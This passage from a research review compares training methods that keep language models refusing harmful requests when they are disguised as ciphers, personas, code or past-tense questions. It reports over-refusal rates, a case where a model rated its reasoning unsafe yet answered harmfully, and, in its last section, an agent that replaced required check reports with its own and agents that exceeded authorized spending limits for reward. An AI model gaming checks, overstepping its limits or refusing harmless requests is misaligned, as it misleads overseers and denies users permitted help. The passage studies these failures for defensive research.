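| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.5% | 46.8% | 42.2% | 30.9% | 64.3% | 38.9% |
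| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 44.1% | 41.4% | 16.1% | 36.9% | 28.5% |

Only A-GCRT on Qwen both raised refusal of harmful requests and lowered over-refusal. On Llama, WIFA-Boost raised refusal of harmful requests by 16 points and over-refusal by 33, while A-GCRT raised them by 12 and 8. With a different source of harmful requests, A-GCRT on Llama raised refusal of harmful requests by only 6 points and over-refusal by 13.

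The Qwen result also depends on the number 5 in the anchor. Replacing it with 2.5, 7.5 or 10 gave over-refusal rates of 29.3, 49.4 and 61.3 percent. Wu and colleagues say they chose 5 before trying the others, but such large differences suggest that this value may not work as well for other models.

The size of A-GCRT's safety gain on Qwen depends on the judge. Average refusal on the five sets rose by 25 points, and about 17 of those points came from the cipher, where refusals rose from 10.2 to 97.3 percent. When GPT-4o judged the answers instead, it classified 97.7 percent of the original model's replies to the cipher as refusals, perhaps because many were nonsense. Average refusal then rose by only 11 points, from 48.2 to 59.4 percent. Over-refusal fell with both judges.

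### Fifteen unseen forms

Wu and colleagues then tested the models on harmful requests in 15 families of disguise that WIFA's training data did not include. These are the average rates of harmful answers:

| Model | Before | WIFA-Boost | A-GCRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.3% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 61.5% | 17.4% | 17.5% |

The large improvement could mean that the models' refusals now depend on the task, whatever its form. It could also mean that many of the 15 unseen families resemble the seven training forms. Several of them use invented personas, as some of the training forms do. Past-tense questions are less like the training forms, yet Qwen's rate of harmful answers to them still fell from 29.0 percent to 4.5 percent with WIFA-Boost and 11.5 percent with A-GCRT. But Llama's rate of harmful answers to requests in cipher rose from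 1.5 percent to 9.0 percent with WIFA-Boost and 7.0 percent with A-GCRT.

The test included no harmless requests, so a model that had learned to refuse any unusually framed request would score just as well. WIFA-Boost made all three models much more likely to refuse plain harmless questions, and this general rise in refusals could explain part of its success. It is a weaker explanation for A-GCRT on Qwen, where over-refusal of plain questions fell, but the model could still have become more likely to refuse unusually framed requests in particular.

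Each training form keeps the original request word for word and adds text around it, so a model could learn to extract the request and react to its wording exactly as before. That would not help with a request in Python or one that uses named variables, where the original words never appear. Slang and technical terms do change the words, and A-GCRT helped little with them on Qwen. Refusals rose from 49.5 to 56.1 percent for slang and stayed at about 50 percent for technical terms. The evidence that training extends refusal to more forms of a request is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes refusal follow the task.

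Some forms of the request also include a claimed purpose, such as academic research, and restating the request drops it. For dual-use requests, developers would need to keep the claimed purpose in the restatement.

### Consistency training

A developer can also train a model to respond to a disguised request as it already responds to the plain one. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested two versions of this at Google DeepMind. One works on outputs. The model answers the plain request, and fine-tuning teaches it to give the same answer to the disguised request. The other works on activations, using this loss:

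loss = average of ‖activation on disguised request − original model's activation on plain request‖²

The average covers every layer and the tokens that both prompts share at the end. To build the training data, the researchers kept only harmful requests that the model refused when they were stated plainly but answered when they were disguised.

Both methods also reduced sycophancy, in this case choosing a wrong answer because the user suggested it. Gemma 3 27B avoided the suggested answer 67.8 percent of the time before training, 79.5 percent after training on outputs and 80.1 percent after training on activations. For refusal, the two methods gave very different results:

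| Model | Training | Harmful answers: ClearHarm | Harmful answers: WildguardTest | Disguised harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 67.8% | 47.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | outputs | 2.9% | 8.4% | 26.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | activations | 52.2% | 24.0% | 4.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | none | 76.4% | 55.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | outputs | 11.0% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
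| Gemma 3 27B | activations | 56.3% | 38.7% | 0.0% |

Training on outputs prevented far more harmful answers, but Gemini also began refusing about a quarter of disguised harmless requests. The French example predicts this mistake, since every disguised request in the training data was harmful. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless requests would fix it, but they left these out to compare the methods in isolation. The last column covers only 105 requests, so small differences in it could be due to chance.

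Training on outputs doesn't make a model represent the two requests more similarly. In a sycophancy experiment on Gemma 3 4B, it moved their activations further apart. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (Gautam, Shah and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training on outputs works through a different learned direction from methods that match internal states. It also found that training on outputs for disguised harmful requests reduced sycophancy. This suggests that the model partly learns to discount added text in general, which is narrower than recognising a task in any form.

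*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto et al., 2026) argues that imitating a fixed set of answers leads models to memorise the surface forms in training. In its method, the model writes its own answer to the disguised request at each step. A frozen copy of the model, given only the plain request, then scores every token of that answer, and training favours tokens to which the copy assigns high probability. Both this method and ordinary output training blocked nearly all harmful answers on a fixed test. But when the researchers trained a separate attacker against each model, it succeeded on 12 percent of new harmful requests for Qwen3-4B after ordinary output training and on none after the new method. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 4 and 1 percent.

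All these methods assume that the model behaves well on the plain request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) tested what happens when it doesn't, by applying seven consistency methods to models deliberately given a fault. Sycophancy weakened in only 12 to 42 percent of runs, depending on the method, and more often grew stronger. Some methods reduced other faults, such as cheating on tests, in up to 80 percent of runs. If a model already answers a harmful request in its plain form, consistency training could make it answer every other form too. Irpan and colleagues avoided this by filtering their data.

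### Training without the refusal feature

The activation-matching methods don't target harm or refusal specifically, but Yu, Do and colleagues focus on the refusal direction, which they call the refusal feature, in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (2025). They found that four kinds of attack all shifted activations in roughly the opposite direction. Restoring the feature to its usual level on harmful requests made the attacks far less successful.

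Their training method imitates such attacks by removing the feature directly:

1. Compute the direction from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and repeat this every four training steps because the activations change.
2. On some passes through harmful requests, remove the direction at every layer and train the model to refuse anyway.
3. Train the model normally on harmless requests with helpful answers.

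With the feature removed, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 53.3 percent of requests before this training and 10.4 percent after it. Ordinary refusal training on the same data lowered the rate to 50.8 percent. Harmful answers to requests that another model had rewritten fell from 29.9 to 11.5 percent with this training, and to 29.1 percent with ordinary training. The model still answered about 97 percent of XSTest's harmless questions, although the training data included 150 other questions from that set.

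This method can repair refusal when a disguise weakens the main signal but leaves other evidence of harm in the activations, because the model learns to refuse based on that evidence. It may also help when the model recognises harm late. With the feature removed, the trained model sometimes began in a friendly tone and then declined. The method doesn't create a representation of harm if the model lacks one. The remaining failures Yu and colleagues describe include requests that led the model to answer in another language or in colloquial English, which differ from the standard English used to compute the feature.

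### Tying harm to refusal

*HARC*, short for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling, trains both signals together. Let h be the cosine similarity between an activation and the harmfulness direction, and r the same for the refusal direction. With m as a target level, the coupling loss is:

harmful request: max(0, m − h) + max(0, m − r)

harmless request: max(0, h) + max(0, r)

The loss therefore pushes both signals up on harmful requests and keeps both from being positive on harmless ones. HARC applies it at the end of the prompt and over the first 32 tokens of the reply. Other terms train the model to refuse explicitly and keep its harmless answers close to the original model's. After training, the two directions were much more closely aligned in the layers HARC targeted, although the formula doesn't directly make refusal depend on harm.

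Before training, the researchers measured the harm and refusal signals for three kinds of disguised request. The results resemble the three possible failures inside a model. Persona framings left the harm signal strong but suppressed refusal, so the model represented the harm without using it to refuse. Rewritten requests suppressed the harm signal in the prompt, and it returned strongly only once the model began to answer, which was too late. Requests put into program code produced little of either signal in the prompt and only a moderate amount during the reply.

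HARC should therefore help least with code, as it does in these results. The ordinary fine-tuning used the same requests and refusals but no coupling loss.

| Model | Training | Harmful answers: rewritten requests | Harmful answers: program code | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 47.0% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ordinary fine-tuning | 4.7% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
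| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 6.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 74.8% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 14.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

On rewritten requests, ordinary fine-tuning worked about as well as HARC. HARC's main advantage there was that it reduced over-refusal, which ordinary fine-tuning more than doubled. Ordinary fine-tuning also made both models answer harmful requests in code more often. The comparison includes no harmless requests in code, so it doesn't give a harm gap for that form.

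HARC is best suited to models that represent harm without using it. Training on the reply also gives it a way to address harm that the model represents too late, though versions trained at only one position prevented about as many harmful answers overall. It can't do much when the harm signal is missing, because it only strengthens an existing signal. On the larger Llama-3.1-70B, harmful answers to code requests fell much further, from 68.8 to 24.2 percent, perhaps because that model recognises more of the harm in code.

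*HARC* suggests including code and other disguised forms among the requests used to compute the directions. Yu and colleagues recommend using more varied language when computing the refusal feature. Neither study tested its suggestion.

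## Training models to reason about the request and judge the output

Training on reformulations can cover only the forms of a request that developers think to include. Two other approaches are meant to make the form matter less. One trains a model to reason in writing about what a request asks for before deciding whether to refuse. The other bases training on what the model's answer would give the user rather than on whether the request looks harmful.

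### Teaching a model the safety rules

In ordinary refusal training, a model sees many requests with the right responses and has to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules directly. OpenAI used it for o1 and its successors, which write out their reasoning before they answer. The method has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
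2. Give a reasoning model safety-related requests along with the relevant part of OpenAI's written policy, and record its reasoning and answers. A scoring model that can also see the policy filters out the bad ones.
3. Delete the policy text from the examples and fine-tune on the request, reasoning and answer. Because the reasoning refers to the policy, the model learns both what the policy contains and how to apply it.
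4. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model to supply the reward.

OpenAI's example is a harmful request written in a simple cipher. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the text, recognised a request for help with hiding from the police, compared it with the policy and refused. Its reasoning already contained the request in plain English when it decided, as in the WIFA training that had models restate each request.

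OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models at both refusing disguised harmful requests and answering XSTest's harmless questions. These models differ in much more than their safety training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. The commentary *On Deliberative Alignment* adds that the disguises in these tests were designed to work on models that don't reason this way. OpenAI also says the training generalizes well to unfamiliar situations, a claim other researchers have examined more closely in open models.

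### Is the knowledge already there?

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, began by asking whether refusal-trained models fail on requests in unfamiliar forms because they can't respond more safely. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,000 harmful instructions with short refusals and 30,000 ordinary instructions with helpful answers. The model then gave harmful answers to 50 percent of past-tense requests and 92 percent of requests that used persuasion. When the researchers sampled 64 answers to each request and counted only the safest, the figures fell to 20 and 32 percent. They concluded that the model has the knowledge it needs but that refusal training doesn't reliably bring it out.

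That test is easy to pass, because a model that refused at random 5 percent of the time would refuse at least once in 64 tries for 96 percent of requests. The result shows that the model can refuse these requests, but not that it recognised the harm.

Adding more of the same data didn't solve the problem. An earlier version of the model was trained on 800 harmful and 2,500 ordinary instructions. The larger set reduced harmful answers to past-tense requests but increased them for the three other unfamiliar forms.

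Wang and colleagues explain this with a result from domain adaptation, the study of how models cope with data unlike their training data. In rough form:

error on new forms ≤ error on training forms + distance between the two in the model's activations + unavoidable error

A model can therefore refuse plain harmful requests almost perfectly and still fail on a new form of request if it represents that form very differently. In plots of the refusal-trained model's activations, plain harmful requests formed a separate group, while disguised ones were mixed in with helpful requests. The plots fit the explanation but don't prove it, because the inequality sets only an upper limit on the error and the plots don't measure the distance.

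### Reasoning with guidelines

Their remedy, Safety Reasoning with Guidelines, resembles deliberative alignment, but its guidelines mostly describe how to think instead of what a policy allows:

1. GPT-4o receives a harmful instruction with guidelines. They tell it to reason in steps, try several lines of thought, reflect on its progress, score the safety of its reasoning from 0 to 1, and base its final answer on that score.
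2. One model checks that the reasoning follows the guidelines, and another checks that the answer is a refusal. The researchers discard responses that fail either check.
3. The model in training sees the instruction without the guidelines and learns to produce both the reasoning and the answer. Users see only the answer.

The table shows the percentage of requests that got harmful answers, with one answer per request.

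| Form of request | 8B: plain refusals | 8B: reasoning | 70B: plain refusals | 70B: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Disguises shared online | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Cipher role-play | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |

None of the safety training used the last four forms, so refusal did transfer to them. The transfer was nearly complete for two of the forms and much weaker for persuasion. Another model, Llama 3 8B, gave harmful answers to 26 percent of persuasion requests after reasoning training, compared with 2 and 4 percent after two methods that train the internal representations directly. The researchers measured helpfulness with coding, mathematics and tool use, which doesn't show whether the models also refuse harmless requests in these forms.

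They also tested disguises that another model generated, many of which used invented roles. The 70-billion-parameter reasoning model gave harmful answers to 58 percent. Adding a guideline about invented roles at the time of the request cut this to 4 percent, but cut the rate only from 94 to 84 percent for the model trained on plain refusals. Reasoning training had made the model much better at using a written rule, though somebody first had to notice the disguise and write the rule.

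### How reasoning changes the refusal mechanism

Better answers could come from the old mechanism working more often or from a different mechanism. To find out which, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained each of three base models in three ways. One version was trained to imitate plain responses, one to imitate responses that began with reasoning about safety, and one on preferences between pairs of responses. The first two used the same 20,000 prompts. Preference training needs pairs, so the third used a partly different set of 11,179 prompts, which makes its results harder to compare with the others.

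| Model | Training | Harmful answers: StrongREJECT | Harmful answers: WildJailbreak | Harmless XSTest questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | plain imitation | 34.3% | 47.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | with reasoning | 6.7% | 45.3% | 42.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | preferences | 1.2% | 21.8% | 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | plain imitation | 31.0% | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | with reasoning | 7.9% | 38.6% | 0.8% |
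| Gemma-2-9B | preferences | 0.0% | 3.4% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | plain imitation | 7.4% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | with reasoning | 4.3% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | preferences | 3.8% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Adding reasoning reduced both kinds of error on StrongREJECT and XSTest, but it made little difference on WildJailbreak, where preference training did best in every model. The XSTest figures come from matching stock phrases, which may miss refusals that a reasoning model words differently.

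These results seem to conflict with those of Fu and colleagues because the two studies used different baselines. Fu and colleagues found many more refusals of XSTest questions after safety training aimed at reasoning, but they compared the trained model with the original, which refused only 1.6 percent. Nguyen and colleagues compared training on reasoning with training on plain refusals. Their Llama version with reasoning also refused far more harmless questions than its base model, which refused 6 percent.

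Nguyen and colleagues then computed a refusal direction for each version. In all three models, the directions from plain imitation and preference training were more like each other than either was like the direction from reasoning training. They also copied activations between harmful and harmless requests to find which parts of each network controlled refusal, comparing the MLPs and the attention heads (the separate units that make up each layer's attention).

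| Model | Plain imitation | With reasoning | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | one attention head has the largest effect | a late MLP has the largest effect | spread over several MLPs |
| Gemma | spread evenly over many parts | uneven, mostly late MLPs | spread evenly over many parts |
| Qwen | mostly MLPs, which promote refusal | mostly MLPs, with the strongest suppressing refusal | mostly MLPs, which promote refusal |

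Reasoning therefore changed the mechanism in every model, but not in the same way. Qwen relied mainly on MLPs under every training method, so reasoning changed what its MLPs did instead of moving control away from attention.

A different refusal mechanism may still depend on wording rather than the task. The copying experiments used only plain requests, so they didn't test this. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that refusal based on attention heads is more sensitive to wording, because the plain-imitation versions of Llama and Gemma were vulnerable to role-play and similar framings. Qwen resisted those framings better but remained vulnerable to encoded text. However, Qwen's base model had already given harmful answers to more than 70 percent of encoded requests, so Qwen may just be better at decoding them. The tests also used only 60 requests of each kind.

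### When the reasoning fails

Reasoning takes time and computing power even when a request is obviously harmless. Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma model wrote out a safety assessment before answering a question about where to buy a can of Coke. It also got 41 to 43 percent of 200 exam questions right, compared with about 53 percent for the plain-imitation version. Qwen, by contrast, scored higher with reasoning than without it. Shortening the reasoning would save time and computing power, but lower effort made models less safe on Fu and colleagues' inferred requests.

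A more basic objection is that a model may reason its way to one conclusion and act on another. Wang and colleagues saw this when they built up their guidelines one part at a time, using the smaller training set:

| Training | Harmful answers: disguises shared online | Harmful answers: cipher role-play |
|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 31.5% | 50.0% |
| Reasoning steps | 30.0% | 2.5% |
| Steps, reflection and a safety score | 11.0% | 2.0% |
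| All of these, with the answer based on the score | 4.5% | 0.5% |

In one case, the model with a safety score but no instruction to use it rated its reasoning 0.0 for safety and still wrote the harmful answer. Requiring the answer to refer to the score corrected many such failures. The two columns also suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on how the request is disguised. Reasoning steps alone nearly eliminated harmful answers to the cipher requests but hardly reduced them for the shared disguises, many of which use personas. A persona can leave the harm obvious, so restating it doesn't help much until the model is trained to base its answer on that assessment.

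Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) later found the same weakness on a larger scale in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. They used seven reasoning models as teachers for six models that didn't already write out their reasoning. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behaviour from before this training. When they sampled eight answers per request, many requests that got an unsafe answer on the first try got safe answers more than half the time. A larger teacher didn't reliably produce a safer student.

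At the last token, the student's activation was closer to that of the original, untrained model for unsafe answers than for safe ones. Generating eight answers and choosing the one whose activation was least similar to the original model's reduced harmful answers by an average of 28 to 35 percent on three tests, and the benefit persisted after reinforcement learning. However, this method lowered scores by 8 percent on mathematics and 11 percent on general knowledge, and it takes more computation because the model must write eight answers.

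A model's reasoning can also follow the wording of a request. When Nguyen and colleagues' Llama model received a request for political misinformation framed as a creative exercise, it reasoned that creative and persuasive content is harmless, classified the request as safe and complied. OpenAI's o3, which was trained with deliberative alignment, made a similar mistake with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a firework composition. In its reasoning, o3 described the one that read like an engineering calculation as a design problem, and it answered in full. It described the other, which asked more bluntly how to do it, as instructions for an explosive device, and it refused.

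### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI used the o3 case to argue for a change in what training rewards. Its refusal training had treated each request as either acceptable or not, so the result depended heavily on how the model read the user's intent. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, still has the model reason about the request but bases the reward on the final answer.

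It begins with fine-tuning, as deliberative alignment does, but the examples show three kinds of response: a direct answer, general guidance without operational detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In reinforcement learning, the reward is then:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high helpfulness score by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. These invented scores for four answers to the firework question show the effect:

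| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full technical details | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| A few details too many | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| General principles and where to get training | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.2 | 1 | 0.20 |

The full answer receives no reward, however innocent the question sounds. The same details are equally risky under either wording, so training no longer favours giving them to one user and refusing the other. A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward, so training also discourages the model from refusing everything.

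The user's purpose still matters under OpenAI's revised policy. The model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms, but it should refuse to give even normally permitted information to someone who states a plan to cause harm. This fits a definition of consistency that compares only requests with the same purpose.

To test the method, OpenAI trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which is less controlled because those models differ in many other ways. The test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, with four answers to each. In the matched pair, safe completions improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on benign and malicious ones. OpenAI also found that the remaining unsafe answers were less severe and the safe ones were more helpful. OpenAI's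 GPT-5 system card reports the same pattern.

The two models' helpfulness scores may not be directly comparable, because OpenAI scored only safe answers and the models didn't give safe answers to exactly the same prompts. If one model gave unsafe answers to the hardest prompts, those prompts would drop out of its average. OpenAI's classifier also labelled some arguably dual-use prompts as malicious.

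General guidance is also hard to get right, and Uppaal and colleagues' test found many generalities that were unsafe. Some researchers prefer to keep a firm refusal and improve what comes with it. For example, *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts activations so that a refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives.

Judging answers also requires a judge that scores them correctly. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains agents to decide when to use tools, gives an example in which a judge compared four responses to a harmless request. A response based on the available files earned the highest reward, 2.5, but a refusal came second with 2.0, even though the judge's instructions were to prefer helpfulness in borderline cases. A model trained on many such rewards would learn to refuse too much.

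### Judging what an agent does

A good final result isn't enough to judge an agent by, because the agent may have broken a rule on the way. Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, describes an agent that repaired every component of a system and ran the required checks. It then replaced the reports with ones it wrote itself, although its instructions said the checks had to produce them. The new reports were true and the repairs were complete, so an inspection of the end state would have found nothing wrong.

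Shen studied stated limits instead of harmful requests, but the experiments show whether a model can learn a boundary that survives changes in form. In one kind of task, an agent completes jobs by using its own computer or by sending requests to an outside service, up to an authorized allowance. It can finish the basic task within the allowance, but it earns more by exceeding it. Code checks the full history of the agent's actions and applies a penalty:

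reward = task score − λ × (1 if the agent ever broke a limit, otherwise 0)

Suppose the best possible score is 0.70 within the limits and 0.95 outside them. The penalty outweighs the gain from breaking a limit once λ exceeds the difference, 0.25. Shen set λ to 1 and trained Qwen3.5-4B with and without the penalty. The table shows the percentage of attempts that broke a stated limit.

| Test | Before training | Trained on task score alone | Trained with the penalty |
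|---|---|---|---|
| Total allowance, as in training | 27 | 75 | 8 |
| Separate allowance for each account | 34 | 81 | 16 |
| Evidence rules that change during the task | 33 | 47 | 11 |
| Changing evidence rules and changing permissions | 58 | 55 | 44 |
| Trained on repair reports, tested on spending limits | 63 | 74 | 63 |

When Shen raised the total allowance and left the rest of the task unchanged, the agent used the extra permission in 94 percent of attempts, so the penalty hadn't just made it timid. The agent also handled new wordings of the rule. Across two wordings and three levels of restriction, only 1 of 288 attempts broke a limit in a way that earned more than any permitted strategy could, compared with 10 before training and 135 after training on the task score alone. Most of the learned restraint carried over to separate allowances, which were a new kind of permission.

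Larger changes in description still mattered. Shen presented the same changing-evidence tasks as warehouse work, financial settlement, manufacturing and public services, with new names for the tools but identical computations and rules. The agent trained with the penalty completed the task without breaking a rule in 88 percent of attempts in the warehouse version but only 46 percent in the public-services version. It did better than the untrained model in all four versions.

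The training transferred even less well to a new mechanism. After training with the penalty on tasks about repairing software and publishing valid reports, the agent broke no limits in 48 attempts at that kind of task. On new tasks about spending within a budget, it broke limits in 39 of 62 attempts, exactly as often as the untrained model. The penalty prevented the increase in violations that came from training on the task score alone, but the agent didn't learn a general habit of respecting limits. The model is small, and Shen notes that stronger ones may start out safer.
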